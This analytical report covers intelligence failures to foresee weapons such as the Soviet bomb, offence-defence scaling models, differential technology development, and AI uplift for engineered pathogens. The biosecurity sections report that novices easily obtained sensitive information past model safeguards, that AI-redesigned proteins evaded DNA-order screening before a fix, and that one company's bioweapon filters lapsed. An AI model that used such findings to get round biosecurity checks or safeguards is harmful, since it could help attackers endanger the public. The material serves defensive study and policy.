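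Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in the Hoover Institution essay *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, identify six points in a technology's life at which it can surprise a government. The science may be revolutionary, or it may arrive sooner than expected. People may find unexpected uses for the technology or adopt it unusually fast. It may have side effects that appear only years later, or combine with other technologies and social changes. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that new inventions will seldom be a surprise, because so much research is public, and that unplanned uses are a greater risk. Soldiers in Ukraine, for example, dropped grenades from hobby drones, which required no laboratory breakthrough that an agency could have watched for.

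### The Soviet bomb, 1949

On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimate back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they narrowed the forecast to the later end of that range, which moved it further from the actual date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a more accurate estimate in 1944.

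The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union was making uranium metal. From December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Only uranium metal production required so much pure calcium, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers later showed that three rail cars of the calcium had left for a uranium plant near Moscow.

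In June 1947 analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in the Soviet Union to supply them. The surveys did not include usable deposits in the Urals, which the Soviet Union was already mining. Western export controls on nuclear equipment added to the analysts' confidence. They also used the American project to estimate how long the Soviet one would take, although the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, had captured German scientists, and knew that a bomb could work.

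The analysts therefore failed in interpreting the intelligence rather than in collecting it. Steury suggests that most of them were scientists who were not used to relying on reports from spies. Atomic energy also got little attention. The office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the subject.

A separate air force system detected the test afterwards. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. Further flights and laboratory tests confirmed the explosion, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimating office had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the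 most probable date.

### Sputnik, 1957

The CIA did much better with the first satellite. In December 1955 it told the Eisenhower administration that the Soviet Union could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 it said this could happen that year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) uses the case to distinguish strategic warning, which tells leaders that an event is likely within some period, from tactical warning, which gives them the date. Eisenhower received only strategic warning. A 1958 CIA review acknowledged that analysts had estimated when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite but had not predicted that it would.

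CIA officials had also warned since 1954 that the first country in orbit would gain great prestige. Eisenhower was not persuaded. He chose a satellite project with more scientific value over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier, and he wanted to keep the satellite separate from the more urgent work on missiles. The public, which had heard none of the secret assessments, panicked when Sputnik was launched. Eisenhower knew from spy flights that Soviet missiles were not far ahead but did not reveal this. Langan Riekhof and Lin list Sputnik as a surprise to the United States, which is true of the public but not of the government.

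### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders began a much larger programme at about the same time, using genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. Moscow ran much of the work through Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research.

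In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Western governments became suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the evidence visible from outside was not enough to show the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. That became clear only in October 1989, seventeen years after the ban, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, chose to defect to Britain.

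Britain and the United States were also slow to act on evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in December 1989, when they also had Germany's future and other urgent business to discuss. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. The Soviet foreign minister's notes for a meeting that August still read "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

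### Iraq, missed and then overestimated

Before 1991, international inspectors in Iraq checked the nuclear sites that the government had declared. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspectors largely missed an extensive secret programme because it used undeclared sites and equipment bought abroad. Its discovery led to wider powers for inspectors.

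In 2002, American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that analysts based this judgement on Saddam Hussein's earlier use of such weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no active programme. Saddam had obstructed the inspectors partly for his own safety.

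The first error probably contributed to the second, because an analyst who remembered 1991 had good reason not to be reassured by a lack of evidence.

### How much a positive result means

Secret weapons programmes are rare, which makes even good evidence misleading. Suppose that intelligence agencies suspect 10,000 sites, of which 1 per cent are weapons sites. Their analysis flags 90 per cent of the weapons sites but also 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It would therefore flag 90 weapons sites and 495 innocent ones.

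| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons sites | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent sites | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All sites | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged sites, 90 are weapons sites, or about 15 per cent. Catching every weapons site would raise that share only to 17 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. An agency with limited money should therefore usually work on reducing false alarms first.

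The flagged sites include 5.5 innocent ones for every weapons site. Acting on a flag alone is therefore worthwhile only if stopping a real programme does at least 5.5 times as much good as acting against an innocent site does harm. More photographs, a private question to the other government or early work on a defence would easily meet this condition, while an air strike usually would not. But if the feared weapon is terrible enough, the same calculation can justify drastic action on weak evidence, even though most of the targets will be innocent.

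A second check of the same quality would raise the share of flagged sites that are weapons sites to 77 per cent. It would also take time and miss nine of the 90 weapons sites that the first check caught. It helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In 1948 British intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, mainly because it thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The CIA roughly agreed that a bomb was still years away, but this was weak confirmation because it relied mainly on the same mistaken belief.

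The US Air Force's detection system worked even though 111 of its first 112 alerts were false, because following up an alert took few resources and did no harm. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test 20 days after the system's filters picked up radioactive debris.

### What AI changes

Faster research leaves less time between the first sign of a weapons programme and the finished weapon. The first report on the Bitterfeld calcium came about 32 months before the first Soviet nuclear test. If the programme had moved ten times faster, the gap would have been just over three months, and checking the evidence could have taken much of that time. A nuclear weapons programme could not really move that fast because it has to build plants, but a weapons programme that consists mostly of software or laboratory work might.

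New weapons programmes may also leave fewer signs to detect. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because making them takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog point out that designing and assembling the bomb can happen in small laboratories. AI could replace some of the specialists a state would otherwise have to recruit, and simulations could replace some tests. Other researchers doubt that states could use these tools well in a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They still expect the supply of nuclear material to limit what a state can do. Biological weapons and cyberattacks need no such material, so intelligence agencies have no comparable bottleneck to watch.

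Much of the leading work now happens in private companies, and officials who follow only military laboratories will miss it. The National Academies committee believes that private investment in some of the army's priority fields is orders of magnitude larger than the army's own. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model, R1, that shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Chinese papers and patents had already shown the progress. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the surprise to a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, and to the assumption that China could not compete without the most advanced chips, which American export controls denied it. But Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of weaker chips. American officials overestimated how much their export controls were holding back a rival in 2025, as they had in 1949.

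AI also adds noise. If ten times as many ordinary laboratories can do work that might hide a weapon, and the number of weapons sites stays the same, the share of flagged sites that are real weapons sites falls from 15 per cent to under 2 per cent. The National Academies committee thinks there may already be too much information, true and false, for analysts to connect. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) argue that modern surprises come mostly from governments putting information together too slowly, not from missing information. This fits DeepSeek and the Soviet bomb well but the Soviet germ programme badly, because the essential facts about that programme were hidden until an insider revealed them.

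### AI as a tool for warning

AI can also help analysts search all this material. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and companies for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found no AI system that could reliably predict where and when a crisis would break out. Some models score a country's instability years ahead, some forecast events such as elections months ahead, and others predict where something will happen days or weeks ahead. Reported individual successes include predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and of Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

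Balakrishnan and colleagues see most promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk across far more data than people can read, and to work out possible consequences straight after a shock. The two main obstacles they identify are that wars and coups are rare and poorly recorded, which leaves a model few examples to learn from, and that some depend on the impulses of a single leader. They assessed the systems of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, but better models do not fill gaps in the records. Their report is about political crises, and secret weapons programmes offer even fewer examples, many of them still classified.

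Some AI tools are designed specifically to find nuclear activity. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because earthquakes caused some of the false alarms before 1949. Other programs search shipping and financial records for suspicious patterns, or satellite images for heat from hidden reactors. Allison and Herzog report promising early results with heat images, but states can disguise what appears in them.

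Allison and Herzog also modelled the competition between concealing and detecting secret nuclear programmes. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. The chance of catching a programme depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10 per cent. Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial demand drives much of the technology, while detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. They assume one secret attempt every twenty years on average. In a second version, states try up to four times as often once concealment is much easier than detection.

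The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years. "Ambitious" means three large upgrades to detection, starting in the first year, instead of two modest ones.

| Doubling time for concealment | Modest upgrades | Ambitious upgrades | Modest, more attempts | Ambitious, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
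| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost removes the risk if concealment improves slowly, but does much less if concealment improves very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more from export controls, limits on access to AI models and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb. They chose plausible numbers and do not present the results as a forecast. The bottom row also depends heavily on the limit set for detection, since concealment can approach 120 while even the ambitious programme raises detection only to 82. A higher limit would give a more hopeful result.

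In the model, when concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. But Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection software can sit unused for years while agencies test it and states argue over sovereignty and commercial secrets.

### Can better methods prevent surprise?

The National Academies describe two schools of thought on whether governments can prevent surprise. The orthodox school holds that they can lessen it but not eliminate it, because people are fallible and the future is unpredictable. The revisionist school holds that better information, analysis and decisions can prevent it. The historian Michael Handel took the revisionist view in 1987, arguing that good intelligence can avert technological surprise even though it has almost never averted surprise attacks. The National Academies committee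 sided with the orthodox school, but added that the same measures help both to lessen surprise and to prevent it.

The Soviet bomb is strong evidence for the revisionists, because an analyst willing to question the uranium surveys could have reached a better estimate from reports already on file. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend methods that might have helped, such as appointing someone to argue against the accepted view, or asking scientists to work out how they would reach a rival's goal with the rival's resources.

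The case of Iraq supports the orthodox school. If analysts become quicker to suspect a weapons programme but have the same evidence, they will miss fewer real programmes and raise more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and a determined state will try to withhold it. Good methods also achieve little if nobody uses the results. The National Academies found no substantive evidence that the army's programmes for imagining future threats were connected to its research. The programme that brought in the widest range of outsiders had no way to turn its ideas into equipment.

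If some surprises are unavoidable, governments need to be able to respond to a weapon they did not foresee. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest writing and rehearsing response plans in advance, and reviewing afterwards why leaders ignored a warning as well as why analysts failed to give one. Coyne and colleagues would measure how quickly a government decides and recovers, instead of how often it predicts correctly.

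Preparing for the worst can speed up an arms race. During the Second World War, Germany tested metal strips that confuse radar, then stopped because it feared Britain would learn of the work. Britain developed the strips anyway and used them against Germany. Handel concluded that a state should assume its enemy knows as much as it does and try to stay a step ahead. If both rivals follow that advice, each will build weapons because it expects the other to. The discovery of the Soviet bomb in 1949 helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb and contributed to a government report the following April that called for a massive increase in military spending.

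## When more investment favours attack and when it favours defence

Being ready to respond to an unexpected weapon helps little if an attacker can always afford more attacks than the defender can stop. AI could make research cheaper for both sides. Whether that would make people safer depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides can do much more.

### The cost ratio and its critics

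Scholars usually measure the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. For a land war, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Glaser and Kaufmann were replying to critics who said scholars had no agreed definition of the offence-defence balance and no way to measure it. Another difficulty is that most weapons serve both attack and defence. Tanks led the German invasion of France in 1940, but a defender also needs tanks to counterattack. Skill and geography matter too. France had plenty of tanks but used them badly, and the German army that defeated it in six weeks could not cross the English Channel. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors combine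 into any balance that substantially affects how likely or severe war is.

These criticisms apply most strongly to a single figure for a whole era, and less to a narrow question such as what it costs to break into one kind of computer system. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

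Researchers also disagree about whether easier attack always makes states worse off. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. If attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and small. This may be true of wars between states, but making an engineered pandemic easier to start would not make it smaller.

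### Why the balance changes with scale

A fixed cost ratio assumes that if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, then $6 million just offsets $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of each side's investment, and ask how it changes when both investments grow by the same factor.

A wall along half a border is almost useless because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length far more than doubles its value. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications in 1940, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

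Their model of an invasion quantifies this. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at one point. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at that point. Each unit in the table is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Units that break through |
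|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force that fits at one point. The two sides have equal numbers of units in every row, but adding units to both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

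The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 depended on concentrating troops. A long deception campaign forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites, while the Allies put so many soldiers ashore at one beach that they got in each other's way. If both sides had had far more troops, Germany could more easily have defended every site it thought plausible.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Attackers value flaws that the makers and users of a program do not know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

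100 × p × (1 − p)

The attacker has 9 usable flaws at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.5, 9 again at p = 0.9, and about 1 at p = 0.99. When both sides search little, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. The number of usable flaws falls when both search thoroughly, because the defender has already repaired nearly everything.

If AI raised both sides from 0.1 to 0.5, attackers would gain, but if it raised them to 0.99, defenders would. Rapid progress would even help here, because it would shorten the dangerous period in the middle.

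The formula assumes that both sides put in equal effort. If a system has 100 flaws and the defender finds 99 per cent of them while the attacker finds half, the attacker has half a usable flaw on average. If those figures are reversed, the attacker has about 50. The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender.

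For more investment to favour defence, the stock of flaws must also be finite. Murphy and Stone point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that new features add flaws and repairs can too. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which flaws keep arriving. In this model, if AI makes both attack and defence four times faster, the average number of open flaws stays the same. Each flaw is open for a quarter as long, but successful attacks come four times as often. If only the attackers use AI, the number of open flaws rises and successful attacks increase more than fourfold.

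Defence does not always win at large scale. In the general version of their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it wins if fully protecting a point makes it safe, and if the defender can eventually protect every point an attacker could use. The second condition probably does not hold for missiles fired at a warship. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of a hundred. The defender cannot keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work.

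### What the formula leaves out

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the update that repairs it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The next table assumes that 30 per cent of systems never get these updates, so attackers can use every flaw they find in those systems.

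| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws in repaired systems | In unrepaired systems | Average over all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 30 |

On average, the late gain for defenders almost disappears. If at least half the systems went unrepaired, more investment by both sides would help attackers at every level of investment. Deploying repairs therefore matters as much as discovering flaws.

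Attackers also choose when and where to strike, and can adapt to the defences they see. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender whose AI becomes less effective per dollar as the attacker's AI learns to work around it. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, the attacker invests in hiding them, and if the defender is good at sorting alarms, the attacker sets off too many to sort. Defenders can recover much of the loss by combining signals from all their systems, because an attacker hidden in one may leave traces in another.

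A defender should invest differently when harm cannot be undone. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a flaw as a race between attacker and defender, and separates preventing a break-in from shortening it. Suppose the attacker needs 300 days on average to find a certain flaw and the defender needs 100. If search times are random in the way the model assumes, the attacker finds it first a quarter of the time. If recovery then takes 20 days, the expected damage is five days per flaw. Halving the recovery time cuts this to two and a half days, and halving the defender's search time cuts it to about three, so the two improvements are worth nearly the same. But faster recovery cannot undo the theft of a secret or the release of a germ. In those cases only the faster search helps, by lowering the chance of an attack from 25 to 14 per cent.

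The number of attackers matters most when a single success would be a catastrophe. If each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten attackers and 95 per cent with 300. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that cheaper expertise from AI will increase the number of attackers, above all for weapons that are hard to make because of the knowledge required rather than the materials.

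Defenders are usually richer and more numerous than attackers, and one of them can write a fix that protects everyone who installs it. They can also search a program for flaws before releasing it. Google, for instance, used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in a widely used database program, and developers fixed it before release. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025. But many firms have spent little because there were too few skilled criminals to attack everyone, and AI may remove that protection.

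### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Starting work on a defence early enough can prevent an exposure window. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed influencing the order of inventions in this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues apply the idea to research funding and regulation. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward defences, safety features and less risky substitutes. This works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

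*Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg based partly on that paper, starts from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability if research continues. On that view, a ban can only delay a technology, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters. Sandberg argues that vaccines would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas if they had come before long sea voyages. In a current example, governments and companies are trying to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers before those computers can break existing codes.

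Defences also have a political advantage over bans, because a single willing funder may be enough to get a defence built, whereas a ban can fail if one capable developer ignores it. Sandberg expects this to work best when the defence acts directly on the danger, improves on something that already exists and produces results that are easy to judge.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that technology should advance quickly, with priority for defences that do not give a central authority more power, since governments can themselves be dangerous. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months, although only 60 per cent of people follow the basic precautions, because most buildings already filter their air and pocket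 devices detect the virus. These defences do not depend on finding every possible attacker first.

### Objections to relying on defence

Some defensive tools are also weapons. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents that can attack, because only such agents can show which flaws an intruder would really exploit. Anyone who steals one can use it to break in. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether inventors could make technologies that work only when used for defence. An air filter comes close, but a program that finds flaws does not.

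Even a purely defensive technology can encourage attack, as missile defence might. A vaccine given only to one side's soldiers would have a similar effect. Air filters and vaccines available to everyone avoid this problem because they also protect the rival.

People are also poor at predicting a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in the research that later led to American stealth aircraft, so they let its author publish it. Sandberg replies that some effects are obvious early, and that people often agree on what would make a technology safer even when they disagree about the technology itself.

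Knowing the right order in which to develop technologies is not enough to bring it about. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings show that governments can bring a technology forward by a decade or more, but both took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and grew out of national rivalry. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that Buterin relies on builders to restrain themselves, when incentives usually decide what people build. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion, one participant doubts that societies would build defences in advance, since even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in them. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because many useful defences need no new science and still lack buyers.

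Buterin was most persuaded by the argument that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up defences will not be enough, and governments will also have to slow down the dangerous work. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Safety rules would normally exempt armed forces, as he concedes, and he considers them the most likely source of a disaster, so slowing them down would take arms control.

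### Questions to ask about a technology

Whether defence can keep up has to be judged one technology at a time. These questions cover most of what matters:

- How many weaknesses could an attacker exploit, and could a defender ever protect them all?
- What does one more attack cost, what does it cost to stop, and how does the ratio change as both sides grow?
- Once someone has developed a defence, how long does it take to reach everyone who needs it?
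- If an attack succeeds, can people undo the damage?
- How many states, groups or individuals could carry out the attack, and how many more could do so with AI's help?

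## Engineered pathogens and the speed of medical and physical protection

People worry about engineered pathogens more often than about any other weapon that faster research might bring, mainly because a contagious disease spreads by itself. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a pathogen that each patient passes on to two others keeps multiplying after its release, and nobody can recall it.

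A contagious pathogen is a poor weapon for most governments because it would soon reach their own citizens. The danger comes from groups that do not mind this and from states that believe they can protect their own side first.

The tools have also become far cheaper. Reading one person's complete DNA cost about $95 million in 2001 and roughly $500 two decades later. Companies now make DNA to order and post it to customers, most of whom do ordinary medical or agricultural research.

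### The convention and its unfinished talks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union broke in secret, still has no inspectors. Diplomats last tried to add inspections in the 1990s, and that attempt failed in 2001.

A working group has spent the past four years on new proposals in seven areas, including verification, scientific developments and help for a country under attack. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article by the American security organisation NTI, delegates made progress in August on a mechanism for reviewing new science. They were still far apart on exports, because some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that could help someone build a weapon. The group then had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review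 conference in 2027.

Those last talks opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still has no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance. The proposed science mechanism would address the first gap by helping governments notice new dangers, but it would not give inspectors access to laboratories.

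### What AI adds to an attacker's knowledge

AI models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test asks specialised questions about experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on an updated version in 2026.

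A model's own score does not show how much a beginner would gain from using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices did not use them as well as they could have.

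The gain from AI almost disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how a virus is made, using harmless materials. Half were randomly chosen to have access to the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

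So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So they also pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

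Biologists often attribute such results to a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire only by doing the work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had given a lot of bad advice. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI who had requested the right materials. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Counting only those 29 as having a workable plan raises the group's success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

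The people who chose correctly may have been more capable, so their 41 per cent success rate is probably too high an estimate for the whole group. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed with a workable plan. Better advice would have solved the problem of choosing a plan, but people would still have had trouble carrying it out.

### Skill, materials and the laboratories' own judgement

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still consider such practical barriers serious. This view has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1993 release of anthrax in Tokyo caused no known infections.

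In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers.

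The companies' own assessments are consistent with this. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and the second if it could replace the world-leading specialists needed to create a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, treats the model as past the first threshold as a precaution and judges that it has not reached the second.

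Biologists who tried to misuse the model under controlled conditions gave it a median score of two out of four, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. None of them rated it equal to a world-leading expert. It made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced a new idea. People who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward.

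In a defensive exercise, however, five biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant disease experts. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

The second threshold has become harder to judge. In June, Anthropic called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, recommends new tests and independent assessments. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic is judging a product it wants to sell.

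Reflection, another developer, reached a more reassuring conclusion from weaker evidence. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either Reflection's new model or a competitor, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Comparing two models with each other is also a weak way to measure what either adds to an internet search.

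In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users' biological research could have aided weapons development, and it banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate. The cases show that scientists ask AI such questions, but not that any of them wanted a weapon.

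Company safeguards can also lapse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap in filtering lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

### Repairing the checks on DNA orders

If AI makes it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen, controlling access to the materials matters more. Many companies that make DNA to order vet their customers and compare each order with lists of dangerous genes. Software does the first comparison, and it works best when an order closely resembles something on the list.

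In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, they used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants that looked different but might work in the same way. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Many variants passed the four screening programs they tested.

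The researchers handled the weakness as security engineers handle a serious software flaw. They first told the authorities and the makers of the programs, then helped develop a fix, and published only afterwards, withholding the sensitive details. The updated programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

This is one of the few biological defences that anyone has measured before and after a repair. Defenders found the weakness first, and software is quick to update. But a 3 per cent miss rate is high if someone can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, a person who tried 23 variants would have an even chance of getting at least one through, although the other 22 would probably have alerted a supplier by then. No one knows how many of the missed proteins would work, since AI designs often fail in the laboratory.

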